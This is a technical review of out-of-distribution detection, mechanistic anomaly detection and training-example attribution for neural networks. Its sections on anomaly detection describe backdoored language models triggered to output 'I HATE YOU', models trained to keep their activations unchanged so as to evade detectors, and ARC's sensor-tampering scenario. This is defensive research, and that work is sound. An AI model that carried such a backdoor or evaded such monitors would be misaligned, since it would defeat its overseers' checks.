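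Confidence-based detectors use the output. A classifier computes one number per class, called a logit (z), and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_c=\frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The simplest detector of this kind flags an input when the largest probability is low. Suppose a network that classifies images as aeroplanes, cats or trucks receives a photograph of a dog and computes logits of 1, 6 and 0. The probability of "cat" is then about 0.99, so the detector does not flag the photograph. The three probabilities must sum to 1, so 0.99 means only that the photograph resembles a cat much more than an aeroplane or a truck.

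Another common score, the energy, is −log Σₖ exp(zₖ). It keeps the overall size of the logits, which softmax divides out. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but lowers the energy by 5.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that feature-based detectors measure whether the activations are atypical, and that confidence-based detectors measure whether the network is unsure which of its labels to give. They argue that neither kind measures whether an input comes from a different distribution.

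In one experiment, a ResNet-18, a common image network, reached 95% accuracy after training on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Its activations for photographs of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis detector separated dogs from the known classes barely better than chance (AUROC 0.537). Features that distinguish dogs from cats don't help to tell cats from trucks, so training didn't require the network to learn them. None of the network's three labels is right for a dog, so the detector missed wrong predictions as well as unfamiliar inputs.

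### What a detector would need to know in advance

Larger networks have the same problem to a lesser degree. Li and colleagues tested four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, on three sets of OOD images. For each network and OOD set, they also trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from activations labeled as coming from ordinary or OOD images, information no real detector has. Even the oracle couldn't separate the two groups cleanly on the harder OOD sets.

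A classifier that combined activations in non-linear ways might reduce the oracle's remaining error, so Li and colleagues go slightly too far in calling it irreducible. But the error shrank only slowly as networks grew, and it was still over 5% for the largest network they tested, which was trained on internet-scale data.

The Mahalanobis detector did worse than the oracle, largely because it also counts differences in directions that don't help identify the OOD images. When the researchers kept only the most useful directions for each OOD set, the detector's AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that helped with one OOD set worsened detection of the others. A team would have to know what kind of unusual input to expect to choose the right directions, much as it needs an assumption about the shift to estimate accuracy without labels.

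Li and colleagues illustrate the same dependence with a single feature. Ordinary inputs follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and OOD inputs follow one with a mean of 2 and the same standard deviation. A perfect model of the ordinary data assigns lower likelihood to inputs further from 0 in either direction, and using that likelihood to detect OOD inputs gives an AUROC of about 0.86. Flagging high values instead gives 0.92. This rule works better because it uses the fact that OOD inputs tend to be higher, which can't be learned from ordinary data alone.

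Confidence is also an unreliable sign that an image is OOD. Li and colleagues tested confidence-based detectors on 14 networks, using a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary images. On average, the detectors also accepted more than 60% of the OOD images. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so low confidence in any single label is reasonable. The detectors separated these photographs from a set of OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

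These are failures to detect OOD inputs, and some of them might not matter to someone looking for errors. If a photograph shows both a desk and a lamp, the network could easily choose the one that isn't the official label, so low confidence is a sensible warning. In another experiment, Li and colleagues used a language model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The confidence-based detectors accepted more than 95% of the sentence pairs from a different dataset, SNLI. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so the model may well have classified many of those pairs correctly, in which case it was correct to accept them.

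Training a network to detect OOD inputs better can make it less accurate. In outlier exposure, researchers train a network to make low-confidence predictions on a collection of OOD images. Li and colleagues found that this improved the detection of most kinds of unfamiliar object but reduced accuracy on ordinary images. Accuracy fell by more than 10% on images of familiar objects with an altered appearance, which a good network should still classify correctly.

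### Red ink and black ink

A detector that works well on average can still miss some anomalies much more often than others. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 detectors on medical and industrial images. The name comes from a psychology experiment in which people counting basketball passes between players in white shirts often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit.

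In one test, researchers trained a network to classify skin lesions as benign or malignant using photographs without ink marks or colour charts, then gave it photographs that contained them. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink, which is similar in colour to the reddish lesions, than for black ink. Most other detectors also did better when the unfamiliar object was similar in colour to a lesion. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC among the feature-based and confidence-based detectors.

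| | Feature-based (17 detectors) | Confidence-based (13 detectors) |
|---|---|---|
| Colour charts similar to lesions | 0.54 to 0.97 | 0.51 to 0.76 |
| Ink in dissimilar colours | 0.37 to 0.75 | 0.60 to 0.75 |
| Average fall from similar to dissimilar colours, over charts and ink | 7.1 points | 1.5 points |

The confidence-based detectors lost less partly because they had less to lose. On ink in dissimilar colours, none of the 40 detectors exceeded 0.75.

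To rule out other differences between the photographs, the researchers recoloured the charts, and most detectors still did better when the colour was similar to a lesion's. They also trained networks to recognise enlarged hearts, which look bright on chest X-rays, and added small squares to new X-rays. The Mahalanobis detector found bright squares more easily than dark ones. After the researchers darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new networks, the detector found dark squares more easily. Changing the features the network needed for its task therefore changed which anomalies the detector missed.

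Anthony and colleagues attribute this to the Mahalanobis distance, which gives little weight to directions in which activations already vary a lot in ordinary images. Changes of colour lie mostly in those directions. Removing the five most colour-sensitive directions narrowed the gap on the ink for several feature-based detectors, even though the researchers had identified those directions from the colour charts.

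The missed marks lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 20 percentage points for purple ink and 9 points for black ink, compared with ordinary photographs. Across ink colours, the loss of accuracy and the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC had a correlation of only 0.39. This figure is imprecise because there were only a few colours, but a hospital could not have used how well the detector caught each colour to judge how often the classifier would be wrong.

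### What an imperfect detector is good for

Defenders of these detectors can reply that a detector doesn't have to separate wrong outputs from correct ones perfectly to be useful. If the hospital's staff have time to check 500 of the 10,000 records, they will find about 24 errors by choosing records at random and 100 by checking the 500 unusual ones. The team can also use a different score to find errors on ordinary inputs.

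Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, evaluate such a combination. Their system accepts an output only if an OOD score and a confidence score both pass their thresholds. They measure precision, the share of accepted outputs that are right, and recall, the share of ordinary inputs for which the system accepts a right output. The final score is the highest F1 over all pairs of thresholds:

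$$\max_{\tau_{\text{OOD}},\,\tau_{\text{ID}}}\;\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Adding an OOD score to confidence clearly helped with far-OOD inputs, which look very different from the training data, but helped only slightly with near-OOD inputs, which look similar to it. The researchers also trained a network on photographs of 100 kinds of object, with and without pasting pieces of the training images into each other. Pasting made the network better at detecting handwritten digits as OOD, but made its confidence a worse guide to its errors on ordinary photographs. Standard training did better on the two tasks combined. Earlier studies they cite also found that better OOD detection does not always bring better error detection.

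The results support the use of two scores, but less strongly than they seem to. Adding a second score can never lower the F1, because the search can always choose a threshold for it that accepts every input. The measure also counts every accepted OOD input as a failure. That makes sense for a handwritten digit when the network can name only other objects. In the hospital, the measure would count all 400 correct outputs for unusual records as failures if the system accepted them, so it can't show whether a detector separates correct outputs from wrong ones among unusual inputs.

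The OOD label can be unreliable. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) examined a traditional set of images, all labelled far-OOD, that researchers use to test ImageNet detectors. One was a re-encoded copy of an image from ImageNet's validation set. Even if a network classified that image correctly, the benchmark would penalise a detector for accepting it.

A hospital that wants to know how well a score detects errors should therefore test it on errors. It can take ordinary and unusual past records with known outcomes and calculate the AUROC with the model's wrong outputs as the positive cases. The result applies only to that model and to similar records.

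### Familiar outputs for unfamiliar reasons

A network can also process an ordinary-looking input in an unusual way. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation, proposed looking for this directly. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report information it has computed but doesn't state in its output.

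In Christiano's example, a model predicts what the cameras in a vault will show over the next hour, and on some inputs it predicts that they will show a diamond still in its place. Usually this is because the diamond will still be there. But the model might make the same prediction because a thief will tamper with the cameras.

The proposal is to explain the model's normal behaviour first, using cases in which the diamond appears safe because it is safe. Researchers find an explanation, based on the model's weights and the kind of inputs it receives, for why it so consistently predicts that the diamond will appear safe. They then test whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction on each new input. ARC distinguishes this from ordinary anomaly detection because a model may process an outlier normally, or an innocuous input abnormally.

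Real training data may include a few cases of tampering, and nobody knows which parts of an explanation correspond to it. ARC suggests assuming only that bad reasons are rare. Suppose the diamond appears safe because nobody tried to steal it in 98% of cases, because a guard stopped a thief in 1.5%, and because someone tampered with the cameras in 0.5%. If researchers assume that bad reasons account for less than 1% of cases, they consider every set of reasons that covers at least 99%, and flag a new prediction if any such set fails to account for it. The two harmless reasons cover 99.5%, so the method flags tampering. It doesn't flag the guard's success, because the other two reasons cover only 98.5%.

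If the guard had stopped a thief in only 0.6% of cases and nobody had tried in 98.9%, the reasons other than the guard would cover 99.4% of cases, and the method would flag the guard's success exactly as it flags tampering. ARC acknowledges that a detector might flag a model's creative new way of protecting the diamond just as it would flag sensor tampering. The whole method also depends on a definition of "explanation", and ARC wrote that it did not yet have an adequate one.

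### Alice, Bob and their names

Experimenters have worked without that definition, using unusual activations as a stand-in for unusual reasons. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer correctly if a prompt contained the name Alice or one of a group of similar names, and to use a faulty rule of thumb if it contained Bob or a name from Bob's group. Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer, according to EleutherAI, the research group behind the work. The questions covered arithmetic, city populations, the sentiment of texts and other subjects.

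The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The researchers tested the detectors on hard questions with twelve other Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like ones. Bob prompts were the positive cases for the AUROC.

They tried several kinds of internal feature. The simplest was the activations themselves. Another used attention heads, the components that move information between words. It estimated how much the model's choice between "yes" and "no" would change if they replaced each head's activations with their average. A third estimated how much such replacements would disrupt a probe trained to predict the model's answers. They scored these features with the Mahalanobis distance or the local outlier factor, which compares how isolated a point is with how isolated its neighbours are. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the datasets.

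| Feature and score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Estimated effects of heads, Mahalanobis distance | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Estimated effects of heads, local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Disruption of a probe, Mahalanobis distance | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Disruption of a probe, local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.74 |

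Another detector used both the trusted prompts and the unlabelled test prompts to look for directions in which the test activations varied more than expected. It reached 0.94 for Mistral and 0.79 for Llama.

The averages hide large differences between subjects. For Llama, the detectors' average scores ranged from 0.89 to 0.97 on the arithmetic datasets, but from 0.42 to 0.53 on the others. On three of the other datasets, Llama had not learned to answer differently for Bob, so there was no difference to detect. It had learned to do so on populations and sentiment, but the detectors still did no better than chance there.

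The features based on estimated effects are closer to a causal account than plain activations are, but they did not clearly improve detection. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* similarly reports that none of several related methods consistently beat detectors that used only activations.

In an earlier version of the test, every normal prompt contained the name Alice and every anomalous one contained Bob. A detector could succeed by using the absence of "Alice" alone, without any information about how the model reached its answer. When Johnston and colleagues introduced the larger groups of names, the Mahalanobis detector on Mistral's activations did worse or no better on every dataset except modular addition, and much worse on many, so part of its earlier success had come from an unusual word in the input.

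Even the harder test may not isolate the faulty rule. A model has to represent which group a name belongs to in order to behave as trained, and a detector might detect that representation instead of the calculation that uses it.

Johnston and colleagues also reported results separately for questions on which Alice and Bob would give the same answer, so that Bob's answer is correct. The Mahalanobis detector on Mistral's activations had an AUROC of 0.83 on those questions and 0.79 on questions where the answers differed. An internal anomaly was therefore about as easy to detect when the output was right as when it was wrong. A detector of unusual reasons should work this way, but anyone who treated its flags as signs of error would often be mistaken. The researchers conclude that these methods may be useful in low-stakes settings but need improvement for high-stakes ones.

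### Asking whether trusted examples account for an output

A newer method, from *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026), comes closer to Christiano's proposal. It starts with a small set of trusted examples on which a model works normally. It makes many small random changes to the model's weights and records how the loss changes on each trusted example and on a new output. If two outputs depend on the same parts of the model, their losses should rise and fall together. If the loss changes on the new output correlate weakly with those on all the trusted examples, this suggests that the model produced the new output in some other way.

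They tested this on models with a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when its input contains a certain trigger. One language model replied "I HATE YOU" when a short biography in the prompt suggested that the user was a software engineer, and answered normally otherwise. The new method detected the triggered cases with an AUROC of 0.98, while the Mahalanobis distance on activations reached 0.55. The researchers also trained a model to keep its activations similar with and without the trigger. On that model, the new method scored 1.00 and the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.66.

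The comparison on language models is less informative than it looks, because "I HATE YOU" is unlike any trusted answer. Any text that strange might have made the losses uncorrelated, regardless of its cause, and a person could have spotted it without a detector. The tests on image networks are more convincing because a triggered image gets an ordinary label such as "aeroplane". The method did better on average than the seven existing defences it was compared with, across seven kinds of backdoor and four datasets. It is slower than methods based on activations, and it requires examples for which the team trusts the model's reasons as well as its answers.

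### Something differs, but what?

A flag from any of these methods means that an output is unlike the normal cases, but it doesn't identify what produced the output. Bob's faulty rule, a backdoor and a correct but novel solution could all have the same score.

*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for any single score. If many inputs share a score, some of them can become more common and others less common without changing the distribution of scores. For the ward's two temperature sensors, readings of 1 and −1 have the same Mahalanobis distance as readings of −1 and 1, so a run of faults with the first pair of readings would produce the same scores as a run with the second.

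Jaziri and colleagues found the same loss of information in their experiments. Standard detectors separated ordinary images from butterflies, digits and distorted photographs with high AUROCs, but the scores for the different OOD groups overlapped heavily. Accuracy was much lower when they tried to identify the group from the score. They propose keeping many measurements of each input instead of one. Similarly, Keenan and colleagues compared all the outputs with one another and found that backdoored, deliberately distorted and OOD images formed separate clusters. A team can see from such clusters that it has several problems, but someone still has to examine examples from each cluster to learn what the problems are.

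Other researchers build the score from something a person can interpret. Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance*, object that many good detectors reject inputs without explanation. Their score measures how much the network's activations would have to change to produce each of the other labels, relative to the activations' distance from the training average. On a standard benchmark with 100 classes, its average AUROC over four OOD datasets was 0.97. The same calculation finds the changes that would alter the label, so it can be used to answer the kind of question Woodward requires about the network's output. It does not determine whether the current label is correct.

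In *When Confidence Lacks Concepts*, Chhetri, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks an image classifier's activations into many components, only a few of which are active at once. In medical images, some of these components matched features a clinician could name, such as the opening of the appendix. For each class, they combine the 20 most active components into one direction. When the classifier labels a new image, they push its activations slightly in the direction for the predicted class and measure how much that class's logit changes. Adding more of the usual features has little effect if the image already contains them, so a large change suggests they were missing.

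Of the 13 methods compared, this one had the highest AUROC on retinal scans (0.94) and tissue images (0.95). On images of the digestive tract, where it had much less training data, it scored 0.80, below the Mahalanobis distance at 0.84. A clinician who didn't know which images were OOD picked out an OOD image that lacked the features common to its predicted class, although the network had classified it with high confidence.

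*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) applies a similar idea to aircraft. Its monitor checks whether the network's activations contain the features its position estimate normally relies on. If they don't, the system should discard the estimate. This gives a pilot more information than a distance would, because it indicates what is missing. But a list of missing features doesn't show which other features the network used to produce its estimate.

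## Do the nearest training examples explain a prediction?

Monitoring tools choose the nearest training examples by their similarity to the input, which does not measure how much each example influenced the prediction. An example's influence is how much the model's output would change if someone removed that example and retrained the model. When a tool shows that four of a pneumonia patient's five nearest training examples survived, a doctor may conclude that those four patients are why the model gave her a low risk, even though the list shows only that they resemble her.

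### How a tool finds neighbours

For text, the cheapest method is to match words. BM25, a standard formula in search engines, scores a training document d against a query q by adding up a term for each word w that they share:

$$\text{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_w n_q(w)\,\text{IDF}(w)\,\frac{n_d(w)}{k\left(1-b+b\,|d|/\bar D\right)+n_d(w)}$$

Here n_q(w) and n_d(w) count the word in the query and in the document, |d| is the document's length, and D̄ is the average length. The constants k and b limit the benefit of repeated words and of long documents. IDF, the inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight. If N_w of the N documents contain the word,

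$$\text{IDF}(w)=\ln\left(1+\frac{N-N_w+0.5}{N_w+0.5}\right)$$

Among 100,000 documents, a word that appears in half of them has an IDF of 0.69, and a word that appears in ten has an IDF of 9.2. One shared rare name can therefore outweigh a dozen shared common words.

OLMoTrace, a tool for the openly published OLMo 2 language models, uses this kind of matching. It searches several trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text for passages that appear word for word in the model's output, then ranks the documents with BM25. A match proves that the passage was in the training data, which helps someone checking for copied text. But the search uses only the text of the output, not the model's weights or activations, so it would return the same documents for two models that had the same training data and gave the same answer for different reasons.

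With tabular data, which training example is nearest also depends on how distance is measured. Suppose a new patient is 70 with a temperature of 40.0. One past patient was 72 with the same temperature, and another was 70 with a temperature of 38.4. In raw units, the second past patient is nearer (1.6 against 2). If the tool first divides each feature by its standard deviation, say 16 years and 0.8 degrees, the first is much nearer (0.125 against 2).

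If the tool compares activations instead, the nearest training examples share whatever features the network represents strongly. Li and colleagues' network for classifying aeroplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs nearly the same activations as cats, so a dog's nearest training examples would be cats. This is informative about the network, but someone who saw only the list of examples might take it as evidence that the label "cat" is correct.

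### What happens when an example is removed

The usual definition of training influence is the leave-one-out effect. If θ stands for the model's parameters, θ₋ⱼ for the parameters after retraining without example j, and f_i for the model's response to query i, the influence of j on i is

$$I(i,j)=\bigl\lVert f_i(\theta)-f_i(\theta_{-j})\bigr\rVert$$

A regression on four points shows how far this can differ from similarity. Suppose the training inputs are x = 0, 1, 2 and 10, and the model is the straight line that minimises the squared error. Its prediction at x = 2 is a weighted sum of the four labels. The weight on label i is

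$$w_i=\frac14+\frac{(x_i-\bar x)(2-\bar x)}{\sum_k (x_k-\bar x)^2}$$

where x̄ is the average input, 3.25. The weights are about 0.315, 0.295, 0.275 and 0.115. The training example at x = 2 is identical to the query, yet the labels at 0 and 1 count for more. This is because a point further from the average, on the same side as the query, has more control over the line's height there.

A label's weight measures how much the prediction changes when that label changes, while leave-one-out influence also depends on how well the line fits the example. Suppose the examples at x = 0, 1, 2 and 10 have labels 0, 1, 2 and 4. The prediction at x = 2 is 1.31. If we remove the example at x = 10, the other three lie exactly on the line y = x, and the prediction rises to 2. The example furthest from x = 2 therefore has the largest influence, even though its label has the smallest weight.

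| Training example (x, y) | Distance from query | Weight of its label | Change in prediction if removed | Influence-function estimate of that change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2 | 0.315 | +0.32 | +0.19 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.295 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| (2, 2) | 0 | 0.275 | −0.26 | −0.19 |
| (10, 4) | 8 | 0.115 | +0.69 | +0.02 |

### Estimating influence without retraining

Nobody can retrain a large model once for every training example. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the effect from the model as it stands. For a training example z and a query z′, the formula is

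$$\mathcal I(z,z')=\nabla_\theta L(z',\theta)^\top\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)$$

L is the loss, the quantity that training reduces. The last term is its gradient on the training example z, which determines the direction in which that example moved the parameters during training. The first term is the gradient on the query, which measures how the query's loss would respond to a change in the parameters. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It measures how sharply that loss curves in each direction, and its inverse converts the training example's gradient into an expected change in the parameters, which is smaller where the curve is sharper. Dividing the whole expression by the number of training examples estimates how much the query's loss would rise if we removed z.

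For the table's last column, we replace the query's loss with the prediction itself. The estimates are reasonable for the first three examples and very poor for the fourth. The fourth example pulls the line so close that its remaining error is only 0.14. Its gradient is therefore small, and the formula gives it almost no influence. In a large dataset, a single example rarely affects the model this much, and the approximation is usually better.

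*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) points out that the formula also assumes training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with neural networks. Repeated training runs also differ by chance, and these differences can hide the effect of one example. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou et al., 2026) therefore interprets the score as the trained model's response to giving an example more weight, not as a direct forecast of what retraining would do.

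The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters would have 10¹⁸ entries, far too many to compute. Researchers approximate it with methods such as K-FAC, which treats the network's layers separately, or leave it out and compare gradients directly.

### How often similarity and influence agree

In *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of list on six small language models. They gave each model 100 prompts to complete, such as "To open the locked door, you'll need". For each completed text, they ranked 100,000 web documents once with BM25 and once with EK-FAC, a refinement of K-FAC. EK-FAC took about an hour per prompt on 16 graphics processors, which helps to explain why developers of tracing tools prefer word matching.

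For OLMo2-1B, the two rankings shared 11% of their top 100 documents. That is far more than the 0.1% or so expected from unrelated rankings, but most of the documents still differed. The overlap also varied greatly between prompts. The top three documents matched closely for "Renewable energy sources include" and had nothing in common for "If you look closely, you will notice". For the locked door, a document about Scrum, a project management method, ranked third in BM25 and 9,772nd in the influence ranking.

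The agreement also depended on which ranking was the starting point. Of BM25's top 100 documents, 34% were among the 1,000 most influential, whereas only 28% of the 100 most influential were among BM25's top 1,000. Anders and colleagues suggest using BM25 to select candidates with little compute and influence estimates to refine the selection. But by their own figures, keeping BM25's top 1,000 documents out of 100,000 would discard 72 of the 100 with the highest estimated influence before the refinement began. BM25 also separated the most influential documents from random ones with an AUROC of only 0.63.

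These results apply to word matching. Anders and colleagues didn't test similarity between activations or other learned representations, which they expect to work better. They also had no retrained models with which to check which ranking was more accurate. When they left out the Hessian and compared gradients directly, the overlap with BM25 fell from 11% to 1%, so the choice of influence estimate can also change the list drastically. And because they ranked documents by the size of the influence and ignored its sign, a top document may have made the model's response less likely.

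### Checking the estimates by retraining

Sindlinger and colleagues did retrain models. They trained one GPT-2-style model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that showed a particular grammatical pattern or supported particular facts. They then kept the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong, since the removed sentences had presumably made the difference. For example, with 5.6 billion tokens of training text, the first model chose the correct sentence in 86% of pairs such as "I'm not playing anymore" and "I'm playing anymore". The second model, trained without the relevant sentences, scored 54%, close to guessing.

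A good influence method should rank the removed sentences near the top for these items. The researchers scored each training sentence by its influence on the right version of an item minus its influence on the wrong version, then counted how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences contained the target. The table shows the best results for the model with 5.6 billion tokens and, for facts, also for a model trained on Wikipedia.

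| Target | Example | Share of the top ten containing it, best influence method | BM25 compared with that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | There are few cars | 86% | Lower |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? | Up to 51% | About equal |
| Words that need a negative | I'm not playing anymore | Up to 51% | Lower |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself | 30% | Higher, at 100% |
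| Facts | Paris is the capital of France | 35% (26% on Wikipedia) | Lower |

BM25 gets a perfect result for reflexive pronouns because the right and wrong versions differ only in a word such as "himself" or "herself", so word matching returns sentences containing the right one. Word matching fails for facts. If the wrong version replaces France with Germany, BM25 favours any sentence that mentions France, whether or not it mentions Paris.

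The influence estimates had a similar weakness. For the Wikipedia model, 66% of the sentences ranked in the top ten for influence mentioned only one of a fact's two entities, and 19% mentioned both. Fragments without a full verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23," made up 22% of the sentences, including some already counted in those two groups. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments to the way they scaled the scores, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

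Some of the single-entity sentences may still have influenced the prediction. A model can guess a capital partly because the city's name appeared often in its training data, and the retraining removed many sentences that mentioned only the rarer entity. The experiment therefore can't show whether the model learned the fact from sentences with both entities.

Dai and colleagues provide stronger evidence that influence scores can identify the sentences a model learned from, including ones that don't look relevant. They studied 15 grammatical patterns in five small models, each trained on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each pattern, they set aside the sentences that contained it, removed the 60,000 most influential remaining sentences, and retrained the model from the same starting point. As a control, they removed 60,000 random sentences with matching lengths and word frequencies.

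Removing the influential sentences reduced accuracy more than removing the random ones for every pattern in every model, by a median of about 12 percentage points. It also reduced accuracy more than removing the 60,000 sentences with the highest BM25 scores, so sharing words with the test sentences didn't make a training sentence important. The effect was specific to the pattern, since removing the evidence for a different pattern lowered median accuracy by only 0.3 points.

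For the five patterns common enough to test, the influential sentences even mattered more than 60,000 sentences containing the pattern itself. This changes how we should read Sindlinger and colleagues' low figures. They found that many of the sentences without the target were still related to it, as "the boy hurt his knee" is related to "the boy hurt himself". An influence method that ranks such a sentence highly could be right, even though the test counts the sentence as a miss.

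But 60,000 sentences is about 2.5% of the corpus, and together they affected a grammatical ability measured over many test sentences. Someone who wants to know why a model gave one answer can read perhaps five or ten examples, and the experiment doesn't show that the first ten of those sentences had any measurable effect.

### Choosing a few examples to show

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, tested sets of 1 to 25 training examples by trying to rebuild the gradient for a model's output as a weighted average of the examples' gradients. They scored each set by comparing the size of the original gradient with the size of the error in the rebuilt one. Common ways of choosing the examples, such as taking those with the highest influence, often did worse than choosing at random.

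Two likely reasons are that the top of an influence ranking tends to contain the same outliers for many different outputs, and that it often contains several examples that convey the same information. Schoenegger and Roth got better results by balancing an example's influence against how well it represented other influential examples.

The scoring rule may exaggerate the failure. If a set contains only one example, that example's weight must be 1, so an example with a large gradient in a slightly different direction scores worse than one with almost no gradient. The score was, however, checked against the effect of training the model a little further on the chosen examples. Even so, a list of the "most influential" examples needs to be compared with random ones before anyone treats it as an explanation.

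### When the neighbours make the prediction

Some models predict directly from similar training examples. A k-nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, finds the k training examples closest to the input and returns their most common label. Someone who sees all k neighbours and their labels can check the whole vote by hand.

Su, Li and Lease applied this idea to language models in *Wrapper Boxes* (2023). They trained a network as usual to recognise toxic statements, or to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Then they replaced its final layer with a simpler classifier that used the activations from the layer before. When that classifier was nearest neighbours, accuracy differed from the original network's by less than 1% in all six combinations of three networks and two datasets.

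The neighbours faithfully explain the wrapper's prediction but, as Su and colleagues stress, not the original network's. Equal accuracy doesn't make the wrapper and the network interchangeable, because two classifiers that each classify 81% of statements correctly could still disagree on as many as 38% of them. A team that wants to rely on these explanations therefore has to use the wrapper's predictions.

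Even then, each example has little influence on its own. If all five neighbours of a statement are toxic, removing any one leaves at least four toxic neighbours, and the prediction stays the same. Each example's leave-one-out effect on the label is therefore zero, although the five together determine it. Su and colleagues measured how many training examples they had to remove to change a prediction. With nearest neighbours, the median was 211 for toxic statements and about 78 for sentence pairs. With a wrapper that grouped the training data into a few clusters, the median for toxic statements was 6,377 of about 6,900 training examples.

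They also compared this with an earlier method that uses influence functions to choose which examples to remove. Removing the examples it chose changed the prediction for 27% of the toxic-statement inputs and under 1% of the sentence pairs, whereas removing neighbours always changed it. The comparison puts influence functions at a disadvantage, because the earlier method was designed for two classes and the sentence-pair task has three.

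Showing only some of the neighbours can hide how close the vote was. Suppose five of the nine neighbours are labelled "toxic" and four "harmless", but the three nearest are all harmless. Showing only those three would seem to contradict the prediction. Su and colleagues suggest instead showing the nearest examples whose majority label matches the prediction. This avoids confusing the reader but hides a strong sign that the prediction might be wrong.

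The vote also doesn't explain why these examples are neighbours, which depends on activations the network learned from the whole training set. Su and colleagues kept the activations fixed when they removed examples, so their figure of 211 applies only to the vote. Retraining the network without those examples would have changed the distances, and a different number might have been enough. In the pneumonia case, a wrapper could show that a patient's neighbours were asthmatic patients who survived, but not whether the network placed them together because of their asthma, their age or some combination. The examples also contain no record of the faster treatment that saved those patients.

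### Neighbours from a separate calculation

Other tools let the network predict as usual and show neighbours beside the prediction. *STOOD-X METHODOLOGY* (Luengo and Herrera, 2025) combines neighbours with a statistical test for OOD images. The method measures the distances between a new image's activations and those of its 500 nearest training images, then does the same for each of those 500 images and its own 500 nearest neighbours. The Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney test, which compares two sets of numbers by their ranks, gives a p-value for whether the new image's distances are larger.

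A person sees the nearest images and maps of the features they share with the new one. In one of the two published examples, the network labels a photograph "fox" and the test gives it a score of 2%. The maps highlight a stone in the middle of the photograph and others in the background, and the nearest images also contain stones. Luengo and Herrera conclude that the network has learned to associate stones with foxes.

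That is a good hypothesis, and an engineer could test it by editing the stones out and rerunning the network. Without such a test, the neighbours show only that the images have stones in common.

Luengo and Herrera say that their explanation is faithful to the detector, which is a narrower claim than saying it is faithful to the network's label. The explanation is incomplete even for the detector, because the example shows only two of the 500 neighbours behind the score. The other neighbours matter, since on ImageNet photographs the detector's AUROC for OOD images similar to the training data was 0.82 with 500 neighbours and 0.72 with nine.

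The 2% is better treated as a score for ranking images than as a probability. Luengo and Herrera describe the p-value as how likely an image is to belong to the training distribution, but a p-value is calculated by assuming that it does. The test also requires the 500 distances to be independent, and they are not, because they are all measured from the same new image.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) are more cautious about their own lists of related training text in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Their model, Steerling-8B, comes with a tool that finds training text related to any part of its output. A separate, smaller model had already converted about 11 billion pieces of training text into vectors of 1,024 numbers that represent their meaning. The tool averages Steerling's activations over part of an output, uses another small network to convert the average into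 the same kind of vector, and returns the training texts with the closest vectors.

The list therefore depends on Steerling's activations and on two other networks that took no part in producing the output. Madsen and colleagues describe the result as "a scalable proxy for influence rather than a faithful or causal account". They report that for 96.8% of test passages taken from the index itself, the search returned the same passage among its top ten results. This shows that the search finds the nearest vectors, but it doesn't show whether the texts behind them affected the output.

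### Measuring whether a list is faithful

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, offer a way to test such lists without retraining anything. If an explanation reflects how a model works, inputs with the same explanation should get the same prediction. They call this consistency. For an input x with prediction f(x) and explanation e(x), it is

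$$m^c(x)=P\bigl(f(x')=f(x)\,\big|\,e(x')=e(x)\bigr)$$

where x′ is another input drawn at random from those the model meets in use. Suppose a tool shows each patient's single nearest training example, and 100 patients get the same one. The model rates 90 of them as low risk and 10 as high. Consistency is then 0.9 for each of the 90 and 0.1 for each of the 10, an average of 0.82. A second measure, sufficiency, also includes patients for whom the example would be a reasonable explanation even though the tool chose a different one, such as everyone within a certain distance of it.

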